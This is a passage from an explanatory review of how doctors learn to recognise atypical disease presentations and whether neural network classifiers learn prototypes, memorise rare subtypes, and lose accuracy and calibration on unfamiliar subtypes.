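Training raised all three scores by similar amounts, so the gap between the most and least typical cases narrowed only slightly, from 19.8 points to 17.5. There was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same 27 cases twice.

Papa and Li concluded that the students were using prototypes. They reasoned that students who relied on remembered cases would do equally well at every level of typicality, because no exact combination of symptoms had come up more often than any other. But this follows only if a remembered case helps only with identical patients. In Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model, a remembered case also helps with patients who resemble it, and a typical patient resembles more of the remembered cases than an atypical one. Both accounts therefore predict the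 gap between typical and atypical cases. A third explanation is that the least typical cases had fewer of the features that separate one disease from another, which would make them harder for any learner.

The experiment also illustrates why a course can't cover every form of a disease. Papa and Li point out that if a disease has ten characteristic signs, a patient can have eight of them in 45 different combinations and five of them in 252.

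### Remembered cases

A single earlier patient can affect a diagnosis too. In *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) had residents (doctors training in a specialty) and general practitioners diagnose skin disorders. Having seen an earlier case of the same disorder helped them more if it looked like the new one. If the earlier case had only brought the disorder's name to mind, its appearance should not have mattered. The effect was still present two weeks later and was about as strong when doctors gave a quick first impression as when they had to argue for several diagnoses before choosing.

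Norman and Brooks estimate that similarity to a particular earlier case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in studies of dermatology. They also report that typical slides accounted for about 40% of errors among residents, general practitioners and dermatologists alike. This is evidence against the view that doctors make mistakes only when a patient departs from the prototype, but its strength depends on the mix of slides. If 80% of the slides were typical, a typical slide would still be much less likely to cause an error than an atypical one.

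Remembering past cases can mislead as well as help. In an experiment by Young, Brooks and Norman (2011), people favoured a diagnosis they associated with familiar details about who the patient was, although those details were irrelevant to the disease. They also reported more symptoms supporting that diagnosis than supporting an equally plausible alternative.

Remembered patients may be particularly useful for atypical cases. Students who are only told in a lecture that heart attacks can be painless have no such patient to remember. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that preclinical medical students did better when they relied on similarity to cases they had already seen, especially when the new case was atypical. Residents gained more from analysing the features. The result is tentative because the study had only 12 students, but an exemplar model would predict it.

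Bordage advised teachers to do nearly the opposite, at least for beginners, because people learn a category faster if they meet its best examples first. In the first year of one well-known medical course built around patient problems, only 4 of the 13 problems matched the disorders that people in the experiments named most readily, which Bordage thought was too few. Teachers can follow both recommendations by starting with typical cases and introducing atypical ones later.

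### Illness scripts

An illness script is a doctor's organised knowledge of a disease: who tends to get it, what goes wrong in the body, what signs and symptoms it causes and what to do about it. Teachers who use scripts have students build them for several diseases and compare them, instead of memorising a list of symptoms for each. A script for heart attack could, in principle, include the painless form and the fact that it is more common in older and diabetic patients.

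*Teaching clinical reasoning to undergraduate medical students by illness script method* (Moghadami, Amini and colleagues, 2021) compared script teaching with ordinary lectures in a randomised trial of 100 students in Shiraz, Iran. Both groups spent about seven hours on three diseases that cause swollen legs: heart failure, cirrhosis of the liver and nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder. On a knowledge test marked out of 20, the two groups improved by almost the same amount, the script group by an average of 4.9 points and the lecture group by 4.5. The script group's final average was higher, 15.7 against 14.4, but it had started about a point higher.

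A second test four weeks later showed a clearer difference. Students taught with scripts averaged 6.1 out of 10, compared with 4.5 for those taught by lecture. Students were given a possible diagnosis and a new finding, such as jaundice, and judged how much the finding raised or lowered the chance of that diagnosis. Their marks depended on how many of ten specialists had given the same answer. This is a useful skill, but the test was based on the same theory as the teaching, so the script group had practised something very close to it. The workshop also used a single patient scenario, and Moghadami and colleagues did not report results for typical and atypical cases separately.

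The benefit may not extend far beyond the diseases taught. In *Illness script development in pre-clinical education through case-based clinical reasoning training*, 32 students averaged 1.63 points per case on diseases their training had covered and 1.15 on others. The untaught diseases may have been harder. Still, we probably shouldn't expect a student who learns the unusual forms of a heart attack to recognise those of a stroke.

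### Mixed practice and look-alike diseases

Textbooks usually put practice examples at the end of the chapter on each disease, so students know the answer in advance. In mixed practice, students first learn all the diseases and then work through examples in jumbled order. They have to decide which disease each example shows, so they may notice the features that distinguish the diseases.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Hatala, Brooks and Norman, 2003) compared two ways of teaching 66 first-year students to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Everyone had a two-hour session with the same practice ECGs. One group saw them one disease at a time, while the other saw them mixed and was encouraged to compare them. On six new ECGs, the mixed group scored 47% and the other group 30%.

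In an earlier experiment, the same team had instead organised the lessons by ECG feature rather than by disease, and had found no clear difference (68% against 63%). The order of the practice examples therefore seemed to matter more than the order of the lessons. However, each form of practice had only one teaching session, and the researchers did not strictly randomise students to sessions, so any other difference between the two sessions could have contributed to the result.

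A later trial at the same university got a different result. Monteiro, Melvin and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule*, taught 80 first-year students to tell 19 kinds of ECG apart. Mixed practice made no difference on tests taken right after each lesson. On a final test at least two weeks after the course, students who had practised one disease at a time scored 34%, and those who had mixed practice scored 24%. Spreading the lessons over three weeks did help. Students taught that way scored 34%, and those who had all the lessons in one day scored 24%.

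Monteiro and colleagues suggest that mixed practice may help only after students know the material reasonably well. This is plausible, because their course covered far more diagnoses than the 2003 one and even the better groups got two thirds of the final test wrong. It would also explain why a beginner gains little from contrasting two unfamiliar diseases. But only 51 of the 80 students took the final test, so the apparent harm from mixing may be partly due to which students happened to stay. Radiology Business' *Med students respond better to spaced out education strategy for image interpretation* describes a third trial, in which 40 students learned to interpret medical images and mixed practice worked better.

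None of this directly concerns atypical cases, but a related method addresses one of their dangers, their resemblance to some other disease. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, a randomised experiment, some physicians were trained by comparing easily confused diseases and concentrating on the features that tell them apart. A week later, trained and untrained physicians diagnosed new cases, some of which followed a case of a similar-looking disease to tempt them into repeating that diagnosis. The untrained physicians made this mistake twice as often.

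When physicians hadn't seen a similar-looking case beforehand, the two groups did equally well. The training kept physicians from being misled by a remembered case but didn't otherwise make them more accurate. It also reduced one kind of false alarm, in which a physician repeats the previous diagnosis and so reports a disease the new patient doesn't have.

*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* supports the same conclusion. Sixty-two residents in the Netherlands diagnosed four cases that resembled ones they had just seen. Those who knew the distinguishing features well gave the tempting wrong diagnosis an average of 0.35 times, compared with 0.97 times for those who knew them less well. The study did not randomly assign residents to these groups, so the more knowledgeable residents may also have been better doctors in other ways.

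### Studying missed cases

Some teachers have built courses around diagnostic errors. In *The Misdiagnosis Tracker*, Mutlak, Saqer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 65 final-year students from three London medical schools. Of these, 38 said they had difficulty recognising atypical symptoms of commonly misdiagnosed conditions, and only seven had been formally taught about cognitive bias.

Over six weeks the students analysed 20 misdiagnoses, some real and some invented. The cases included a heart attack that doctors had mistaken for an inflamed stomach, a stroke mistaken for vertigo and a blood clot in the lung mistaken for anxiety. The students worked in small groups to identify what had gone wrong, wrote reports and discussed them with clinical teachers.

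The students' average rating of their own understanding of atypical presentations rose from 3.1 to 4.6 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt confident about managing diagnostic errors rose from 40% to 89%. But they never took a test of diagnosis, so we don't know whether they became better at it. They had volunteered because the subject interested them, and there was no comparison group, so ordinary experience on the wards could account for part of the change. Greater confidence without greater accuracy might even do harm if it makes doctors less willing to reconsider a diagnosis.

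Harada and colleagues mention earlier studies suggesting that doctors who know specific atypical patterns make fewer errors. If so, a course like this could well be useful, but that would need to be tested on new patients or new cases.

Simulated patients make practice more realistic. An actor or a computer program can simulate a stroke that appears as dizziness many times in one afternoon, while a trainee might wait months to see one on the ward. The teacher also knows the correct diagnosis, which isn't always true with real patients. Liberman and colleagues used simulated strokes to measure doctors' accuracy, not to teach them, so their experiment doesn't show how much such practice helps.

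Courses made up of missed diagnoses could also teach students to suspect serious disease too readily. None of Mutlak and colleagues' 20 cases was a false alarm, such as anxiety that doctors had treated as a blood clot. The physicians in Liberman and colleagues' study already mistook most of the migraines for strokes, so more suspicion doesn't always improve diagnosis.

Training can add many false alarms when the disease is uncommon among patients who have the symptom. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 dizzy patients are having a stroke. Before a course, doctors suspect a stroke in 26 of the 40 (65%) and in 48 of the other 960 (5%). After it, they suspect one in 36 of the 40 (90%) and in 144 of the 960 (15%). They catch ten more strokes but send 96 more people for scans they didn't need. That may be worthwhile, given the harm a missed stroke can do. But a test that contained only strokes would show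 the rise from 65% to 90% and not the added false alarms. Neither Moghadami and colleagues nor Mutlak and colleagues measured false alarms of this kind.

### Pictures of darker skin

When doctors know certain rashes only from pale skin, showing them pictures of the same rashes on darker skin seems a simple remedy. Teachers have added such pictures to lectures, textbooks and online collections, and in 2020 a London medical student helped to produce a free handbook of clinical signs on black and brown skin.

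The experiments on remembered cases give good reason to expect this to work. Brooks and colleagues found that an earlier case of a disorder helped less in diagnosing a new one when the two looked different, and colour is a large part of how a rash looks. But they didn't test skin colour, so it isn't clear whether a student who has learned eczema from twenty pictures of pale skin would need one picture of dark skin or several.

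Much of the discussion is about how many pictures of darker skin a textbook contains, but that number doesn't show whether students have become better at diagnosis. A better test would randomly assign students to the old or new pictures and then have them diagnose photographs of both light and dark skin. Some photographs should show harmless conditions, to check whether students have started to overdiagnose disease. There seems to be no study of whether changing the pictures has led to earlier diagnosis for patients with darker skin.

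### Changes outside the classroom

In a 2021 guideline, the main American heart organisations discouraged the term "atypical chest pain" and advised doctors to describe the pain as cardiac, possibly cardiac or noncardiac. The old term was a problem because one doctor might write "atypical" to mean the pain was unusual for a heart attack, and another might think it meant the patient wasn't having one. "Possibly cardiac" makes it harder to dismiss the patient by accident.

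The guideline also treats breathlessness and fatigue as symptoms that can take the place of chest pain, which matters more for patients who have no pain. No one yet knows whether the new wording has led doctors to miss fewer heart attacks.

Public campaigns try to reach patients before they see a doctor. This could help a good deal, because patients without chest pain tend to come to hospital later. The American Heart Association has run a campaign for women, Go Red for Women, since 2004. But in the association's own surveys, the share of American women who knew that heart disease was the leading cause of death in women fell from 65% in 2009 to 44% in 2019. The campaign didn't solve the problem, though the share might have fallen further without it.

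Most women who have a heart attack have chest pain. If a campaign tells women that their heart attacks feel different from men's, a woman with crushing chest pain might decide she isn't having one. A safer message would be that chest pain is the most common symptom in both sexes, but some people have no chest pain.

Another approach relies less on the doctor recognising anything. A hospital can require an ECG for every older patient who arrives breathless, faint or weak, even if no one suspects a heart problem. Checklists similarly make the doctor consider each dangerous cause of a symptom before settling on a harmless one. The students in Mutlak and colleagues' course recommended checklists, which the course didn't test.

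Blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, can detect a heart attack that causes no pain. They also produce false alarms, because other illnesses can damage the heart. The High-STEACS trial measured whether a more sensitive version of the test helped patients. It covered 48,282 people with suspected acute coronary syndrome at ten Scottish hospitals, which switched to the new test at different times. Of the patients found to have heart damage, 17% had damage that only the new test detected. These patients were no less likely to have another heart attack or die of heart disease within a year if their doctors had seen the new result than if they hadn't. The trial included only people whose doctors already suspected a heart problem, so it couldn't show how the test would affect patients whose symptoms had raised no suspicion.

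## Do neural networks learn prototypes?

Doctors seem to use both summaries of a disease and memories of particular patients, and a neural network might do the same. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the final layer uses the last of these lists to choose a category. If the network learns only one average representation per category, it will probably do badly on atypical members. If it also retains information about individual examples, it may recognise an unusual case that resembles one it was trained on.

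There is good evidence for both. Most of it dates from 2017 to 2023 and comes from image classifiers that are small by today's standards.

### Typicality in a simple network

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network receives the identity of an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. The input x passes through two sets of weights, so the prediction is W₂W₁x. Although a single set of weights could compute the same thing, using two changes how the network learns it.

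A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the associations between items and properties into separate distinctions, such as animals versus plants or birds versus fish. Each distinction has three parts:

- a strength s, which measures how much of the pattern in the data it accounts for
- a number v for each item, which gives the item's position on the distinction
- a number u for each property, which measures how strongly the property goes with one side or the other

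Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its v value. On the bird-fish distinction, typical birds are at one end, typical fish are at the other, and a rose is near the middle. The list of u values serves as the prototype. Apart from a scaling factor, an item's typicality is the sum of its properties, each weighted by that property's value in the prototype. The prototype is, again apart from scaling, the sum of all the items' property lists, each weighted by that item's typicality. Rosch and Mervis also scored items by adding up attributes, but in Saxe and colleagues' definition the whole data set determines each attribute's weight.

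Each distinction adds u × s × v to the predicted strength of a property. If v is 0.4 for a sparrow and 0.1 for a penguin, the bird-fish distinction adds four times as much to the prediction "has feathers" for the sparrow as for the penguin. Any performance measure that rises with predicted strength will therefore be higher for typical items.

The strength s also determines the order of learning. The time to learn a distinction is roughly proportional to (1/s) × ln(s/ε), where ε is its tiny starting value, so a distinction twice as strong takes about half as long. Broad distinctions are usually the strongest, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. In between, it wrongly predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has learned what animals have in common but not yet how fish differ from birds. A network with one set of weights learns all the distinctions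 at about the same time and never makes this mistake.

If a category is too small or too faint, the network doesn't pick it out at all. Suppose a category has Kₒ items that tend to share K_f features, in a noisy data set of Nₒ items and N_f features. Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as

C = SNR × Kₒ × K_f / √(Nₒ × N_f)

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the features become more common inside the category than outside it. The network learns the category only if its coherence, C, is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. With 20 items instead of 40, the coherence falls to 0.63 and the network misses the category. A network could therefore miss an uncommon subtype even with 20 examples of it in the training data.

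These results don't show that every neural network learns prototypes. If the middle layer has enough units and training continues to the end, the network adds up all the distinctions, including the weak ones, and reproduces the properties of every item, even the penguin. The broad averages dominate only early in training or in a network too small to hold the finer distinctions. Each item also has its own input, so the network never has to classify a penguin it hasn't seen.

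### Neural collapse

Stronger evidence for prototypes comes from ordinary image classifiers. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) looked at what happens when training continues after a network already classifies every training example correctly. The representations keep changing and settle into a simple pattern called neural collapse. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* lists its four parts:

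- The last-layer representations of all the training examples in a class converge on the class average.
- The class averages spread out until they are all equally far apart. Three classes would form an equilateral triangle.
- The weights of the final layer line up with the class averages.
- The network gives each input the label of the nearest class average.

The last of these is the decision rule that psychologists call a prototype model. But collapse is a success for an atypical training example. If a painless heart attack ends up at the same point as the painful ones, the network has learned to treat it as a heart attack. The danger is that a painless heart attack that wasn't in the training data will land somewhere else.

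Researchers disagree about whether new examples collapse too. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that they did not in a standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training examples went with worse results on new ones. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, cite another study that found collapse on new examples and even new classes. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that real networks don't collapse each class to a single point at all. Some of this disagreement is probably about degree, since representations can become much more compact without becoming identical.

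Neural collapse can also result from memorisation, so it doesn't show that the network has found what the members of a class have in common. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which it occurred with random labels. The pictures in each "class" had nothing in common except their label, so the network must have memorised each picture's label and then clustered the pictures with the same label around an average.

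Chatbots may not have prototypes of this kind either. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes neural collapse as a property of classifiers rather than of models that generate text or images.

### Whether subtypes survive the collapse

If collapse were complete, the last layer would contain no trace of the subtypes within a class. Yang and colleagues tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, deer and truck. They trained a classifier on only the merged labels, which didn't distinguish dogs from airplanes, for example.

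The representations did collapse into five clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data. Yang and colleagues then used software to split each of the five clusters in two, which gave them ten new labels. A simple classifier trained on the representations with these labels reached over 93% accuracy on new pictures, about the same as a network trained on the original ten classes.

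The smaller clusters appeared early in training, before the five large ones. This fits Saxe and colleagues' account, in which networks learn the stronger patterns in the data first. Dogs look like other dogs and not like airplanes, so "dog" is a stronger pattern than "airplane or dog". The order doesn't contradict the idea that networks learn broad categories before narrow ones, because "airplane or dog" is a broad category only in name.

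Networks preserve subtypes less well when they look alike, as the forms of a disease often do. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used 20 natural categories with five subtypes each. The network mixed up bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, although it kept both two-wheelers apart from buses and trains. An older network design, VGG, didn't preserve the subtypes even in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Each hidden class in that experiment made up half of its merged class, so the experiment didn't test whether a network would preserve a subtype making up only 2% of a class.

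Some ordinary classes seem to split into subtypes by themselves. Jamroż and Kurdziel (2022), in *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, modelled the shape of each class in the later layers of ResNets, a common type of image classifier. The classes fell into two groups. In one, the members of a class formed a single broad cloud, while in the other they seemed to form several separate, compact clusters. The networks also memorised more individual examples from the classes with separate clusters. However, Jamroż and Kurdziel inferred the clusters indirectly because their method couldn't count them reliably. The two groups also didn't appear in a plain network without the ResNet design.

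### Why a network may need to memorise

The best image classifiers of the 2010s typically fitted 95% to 100% of their training examples, even when they got only 50% to 80% of new ones right. They must have fitted many oddities and labelling mistakes. Such memorisation seems like a fault, because the usual advice is to learn the general pattern and ignore oddities, since some of them are just mistakes.

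Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that this is the best strategy when the data has a long tail, meaning many rare subtypes that together make up a large share of cases. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subtypes with unequal shares, much like the formula for p(x|y) given earlier. The learner isn't given these shares, and it often can't predict a subtype's class until it has trained on a member of that subtype.

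Feldman's measure of memorisation for a training example i is

mem(i) = Pr(correct on i after training with i) − Pr(correct on i after training without i)

The probabilities are over repeated training runs, which differ by chance. If a network gets a typical heart attack right in 99% of runs with that patient in the training data and in 98% of runs without, the score is 0.01. If the figures for a painless heart attack are 90% and 20%, the score is 0.7. A high score means that the network's answer depends on having trained on the patient's record, not that the network has stored a copy of it.

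A case from Feldman shows why lone examples (training records that are the only one of their subtype) matter. Half of all patients come from 500 subtypes, each with a share of one in 1,000, and the other half come from 500,000 subtypes, each with a share of one in a million. On average, 1,000 training records will contain about 184 lone examples from the more common subtypes and about 500 from the very rare ones. Memorising one of the 184 will help with one in every 1,000 future patients, while memorising one of the 500 will hardly ever help. But the learner can't tell them apart, because each subtype has appeared exactly once, so it has to memorise all 684 to get the benefit of the 184.

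The general result is a lower limit on the extra error, compared with the best possible learner:

extra error ≥ τ × (number of lone examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected share of a subtype that has appeared exactly once in n samples. If α is a subtype's share and E is an average over subtypes,

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 samples from 50,000 items, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the samples are lone examples. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guessed on those items would be right a tenth of the time. Guessing would add about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, to the 15% error that even the best learner makes.

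Memorisation matters this much only under two conditions. First, some subtypes must have shares near 1/n. If every subtype is either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring lone examples adds almost no error. Second, the learner must be unable to infer the label from other examples. A painless heart attack can cause the same changes on an electrocardiogram as a painful one, so a model that receives the electrocardiogram may not need to have seen a painless case.

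The argument is also weaker for medicine than for photographs because Feldman's main model gives every subtype a single correct label, while different diseases often share symptoms. If most breathless patients without pain have something other than a heart attack, a model that memorised one who had a heart attack might raise false alarms about the rest. But Feldman also extends the theory to data with some wrong labels, and memorising a lone example still helps there as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other.

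### What happens without the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per collection, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with a given example to those trained without it. They chose this method because leaving out each example in turn would have taken millions of training runs.

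On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. Feldman and Zhang found that some of the highly memorised pictures were mislabelled or unrecognisable and others were correctly labelled but atypical, a mixture the theory predicts.

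They then looked for individual training images that helped the model classify particular test images of the same class. They counted a pair if the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images affected | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
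| Of these, affected by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

For CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed every training image that appeared in a pair, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and trained new networks. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The removed images therefore helped almost only with a few similar test images, as expected under an exemplar model.

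Some of the effect comes from how people collected the images. The strongest pairs were nearly always duplicates or photographs from the same series, and recognising those is much easier than recognising a new patient. But over 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of these were pictures that looked alike but didn't come from the same series.

Another of Feldman and Zhang's experiments helps to reconcile memorisation with neural collapse. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 examples had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already moved the unusual examples close to the rest of their class, so the final layer could classify them without memorising them. A network can therefore classify by the nearest class average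 in its final layer and still depend on individual training examples, because those examples shaped the earlier layers.

### Fitting prototype and exemplar models

Psychologists have also combined neural networks with their models of human categorization. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, used 302,778 human judgements of whether tiny pictures showed a bird or a plane. They fed a network's representations of the pictures into prototype and exemplar models and tested how well each predicted the judgements. An exemplar model did best, but several prototype models came close. The simplest prototype models, which make rigid assumptions about the shape of a category, did worse.

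This study tested how people categorise. The network only supplied a description of each picture, so the results don't show which rule the network itself used. The pictures were also unusually ambiguous, because the original project had picked ones its models were least certain about.

Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, built the rules into the networks instead. They replaced the final layer with learned points, or centres, for each class, and the network classified a picture by its distance from them. A model with one centre per class is a prototype model, one with 5,000 per class, one for each training picture in the class, is an exemplar model, and anything in between is a mixture model. The table gives averages over ten training runs on CIFAR-10 for the more accurate of their two network designs, with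 the simplest version of the prototype model. A lower mismatch means the network's uncertainty was closer to that of people who had labelled the same pictures.

| Final layer | Accuracy | Mismatch with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 0.78 |
| Prototype (one centre per class) | 92.3% | 0.55 |
| Mixture (best number of centres) | 92.5% | 0.45 |
| Exemplar (5,000 centres per class) | 92.1% | 0.57 |

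The mixture model did best on both measures, with the highest accuracy at about 25 centres per class and the closest match with people at about 10. But the differences in accuracy are tiny, and the mixture had an advantage because Singh and colleagues could choose its best number of centres. The "exemplars" also weren't quite remembered cases, since training could move them away from the pictures they started from.

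Neither study settles whether an ordinary network is closer to a prototype or an exemplar model. The small differences in accuracy suggest that the final layer's rule matters less than one might expect, at least for average accuracy. Even with one centre per class, the earlier layers can learn to bring dissimilar members of a class together, as they do in neural collapse.

### Compression, regularisation and privacy

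If a network needs to memorise lone examples, anything that limits memorisation will do the most harm to rare subtypes. Regularisation, for example, penalises complicated models during training. Fitting a lone example that doesn't follow the general pattern makes a network more complicated but removes only one training error. Fitting a common subtype may remove thousands of errors, which outweighs the penalty. Under strong regularisation, lone examples are therefore the first that a network fails to fit. Compression, which makes a network smaller and reduces the computation needed to run it, has a similar effect because it leaves less capacity for exceptions.

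Differential privacy limits memorisation by guaranteeing mathematically that no single training record can change a model's behaviour much, so that outsiders can't work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In the version Feldman analyses, changing the label of one record can multiply the probability of any answer by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. A smaller ε means more privacy.

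Suppose there are ten equally likely classes and the other records give no clue to a subtype's label. With ε at 1, a model that has seen one member of the subtype can label it correctly at most 27% of the time (0.1 × e). With two members the limit rises to 74% (0.1 × e²), and with three or more there is effectively no limit. The guarantee hardly affects a subtype with hundreds of members but makes a subtype nearly impossible to learn from a single patient.

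Feldman also calculates the loss of accuracy for whole groups of people, again with ten classes and a Zipf distribution. In this example, no memorisation score can exceed 0.5.

| Training examples from the group | Subtypes in the group | Error of the best possible learner | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
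| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If the first two rows were a majority and a minority in the same data set, the limit would harm the minority more than twice as much as the majority. The third row shows that the limit can also harm a large group in this way if its cases are more varied.

Experiments support the theory on this point. Feldman cites privacy-preserving training methods that reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% without privacy protection, and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8%. Other studies Feldman cites found that privacy protection and compression both reduced accuracy more for smaller groups, and that errors increased most on atypical examples. This creates a conflict for hospitals, because the record of the only painless heart attack in a dataset may be the most useful one to memorise and also the one that puts a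 patient's privacy most at risk.

### Subtypes with no examples

Memorisation can't help with a subtype that is missing from the training data. In Feldman's example with 50,000 samples, about 17% of future cases would come from subtypes that the learner had never seen. A learner that memorised all its training data would still have to guess on those cases, and wrong guesses on them account for its entire 15% error rate.

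Real networks should do better than that, because Feldman's example assumes that the known subtypes reveal nothing about the unknown ones. A network that has learned about cars and trucks has some chance of recognising a bus as a vehicle. Recognising a new subtype is much harder if it lacks the features that the known ones share, which is how most definitions describe an atypical presentation. The new case may then be closer to the average of another class.

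More data reduces the problem. In the table above, a group with five times as many examples and the same number of subtypes has an unavoidable error of 1.8% instead of 11.3%. Today's large pretrained models are trained on far more data than these image classifiers were, so their data probably includes many more unusual cases. But they are usually trained on most of it only a few times, while the image classifiers were trained on theirs repeatedly until they fitted nearly all of it. A large model may therefore memorise a smaller proportion of its lone examples, and we can't learn how much smaller from experiments on small image classifiers.

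## Do classifiers lose accuracy and confidence on unfamiliar subtypes?

Image classifiers often do badly on subtypes that are missing from their training data. On four of the five datasets that Su and colleagues tested, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points for new subtypes, while the classifiers' confidence fell much less.

### Training on some subtypes and testing on others

The standard test is to train a classifier on some subtypes of a broad category and test it on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran an early version in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018). They used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broad categories of five subtypes each, and trained a network to name only the broad category. They left out one, two, three or four subtypes per category and averaged the results. The network mislabelled 13.2% of pictures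 from the subtypes it had trained on and 59.7% of pictures from the subtypes left out.

They also ran a test with computer icons, leaving 50 subtypes, such as the ducks in the "bird" category, out of the training data. Three networks labelled only 57.5% to 60.0% of the missing subtypes correctly. The same kinds of network scored over 97% on new versions of icons they had trained on, so a general shortage of training data doesn't explain the failure.

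Two years later, Santurkar and colleagues made the test more systematic with a set of benchmarks called BREEDS. BREEDS arranges the 1,000 classes of ImageNet in a tree, with single classes at the tips and broader categories at the branches. Researchers choose a level of the tree, which determines how broad the categories are, and divide the classes under each branch between training and testing. Both sets of photographs come from ImageNet, so they differ mainly in subtype rather than source. Santurkar and colleagues also gave the tasks to people to check that they were feasible.

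### Accuracy falls further than confidence

The early tests measured only accuracy. Su and colleagues also measured confidence, meaning the probability a classifier assigns to its top answer. If confidence fell along with accuracy, users would at least have some warning.

They used five datasets:

- ImageNet-25 has 25 broad categories that Hendrycks and Dietterich had chosen, with 383 subtypes for training and 3,872 new ones for testing.
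- Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are BREEDS tasks. Each category has two subtypes for training and two for testing.
- iNaturalist has 25 biological orders, with 3,427 species for training and another 3,427 for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has three subtypes per category for training and two for testing.

They trained five network designs from scratch, starting with random weights and using only the task's own pictures. The designs were AlexNet (2012), two ResNets, and the more modern ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T. They used only the two smallest designs on CIFAR-100 because its pictures are tiny, for a total of 22 combinations.

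The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on the other datasets. The last column is the calibration error. To calculate it, Su and colleagues sorted the predictions into 15 bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar → new subtypes | Confidence, familiar → new | Calibration error, familiar → new (points) |
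|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% → 44.8% | 90.9% → 78.5% | 6.2 → 33.8 |

Taken at face value, the confidence figures on ImageNet-25 imply 66 errors per 1,000 pictures of familiar subtypes and 177 per 1,000 pictures of new ones. The actual numbers were 90 and 393.

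Calibration error rose in all 22 combinations. The two modern designs had the largest increases on all three tasks built from ImageNet, possibly because they usually need more data than these tasks provide. Still, the results suggest that a newer design alone does not prevent calibration error from rising.

Confidence also became less useful for picking out wrong answers. In ImageNet-25, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time on familiar subtypes, but 78% of the time on new ones. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore miss more errors on new subtypes.

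### New subtypes compared with damaged pictures

Confidence falls noticeably when a picture is blurred or noisy. To compare this with the effect of new subtypes, Su and colleagues damaged pictures of familiar subtypes in 15 ways, at five strengths each. For each kind of damage, they estimated how much ResNet-50's confidence would fall at the strength that reduced its accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points with damage and 9.9 points with new subtypes.

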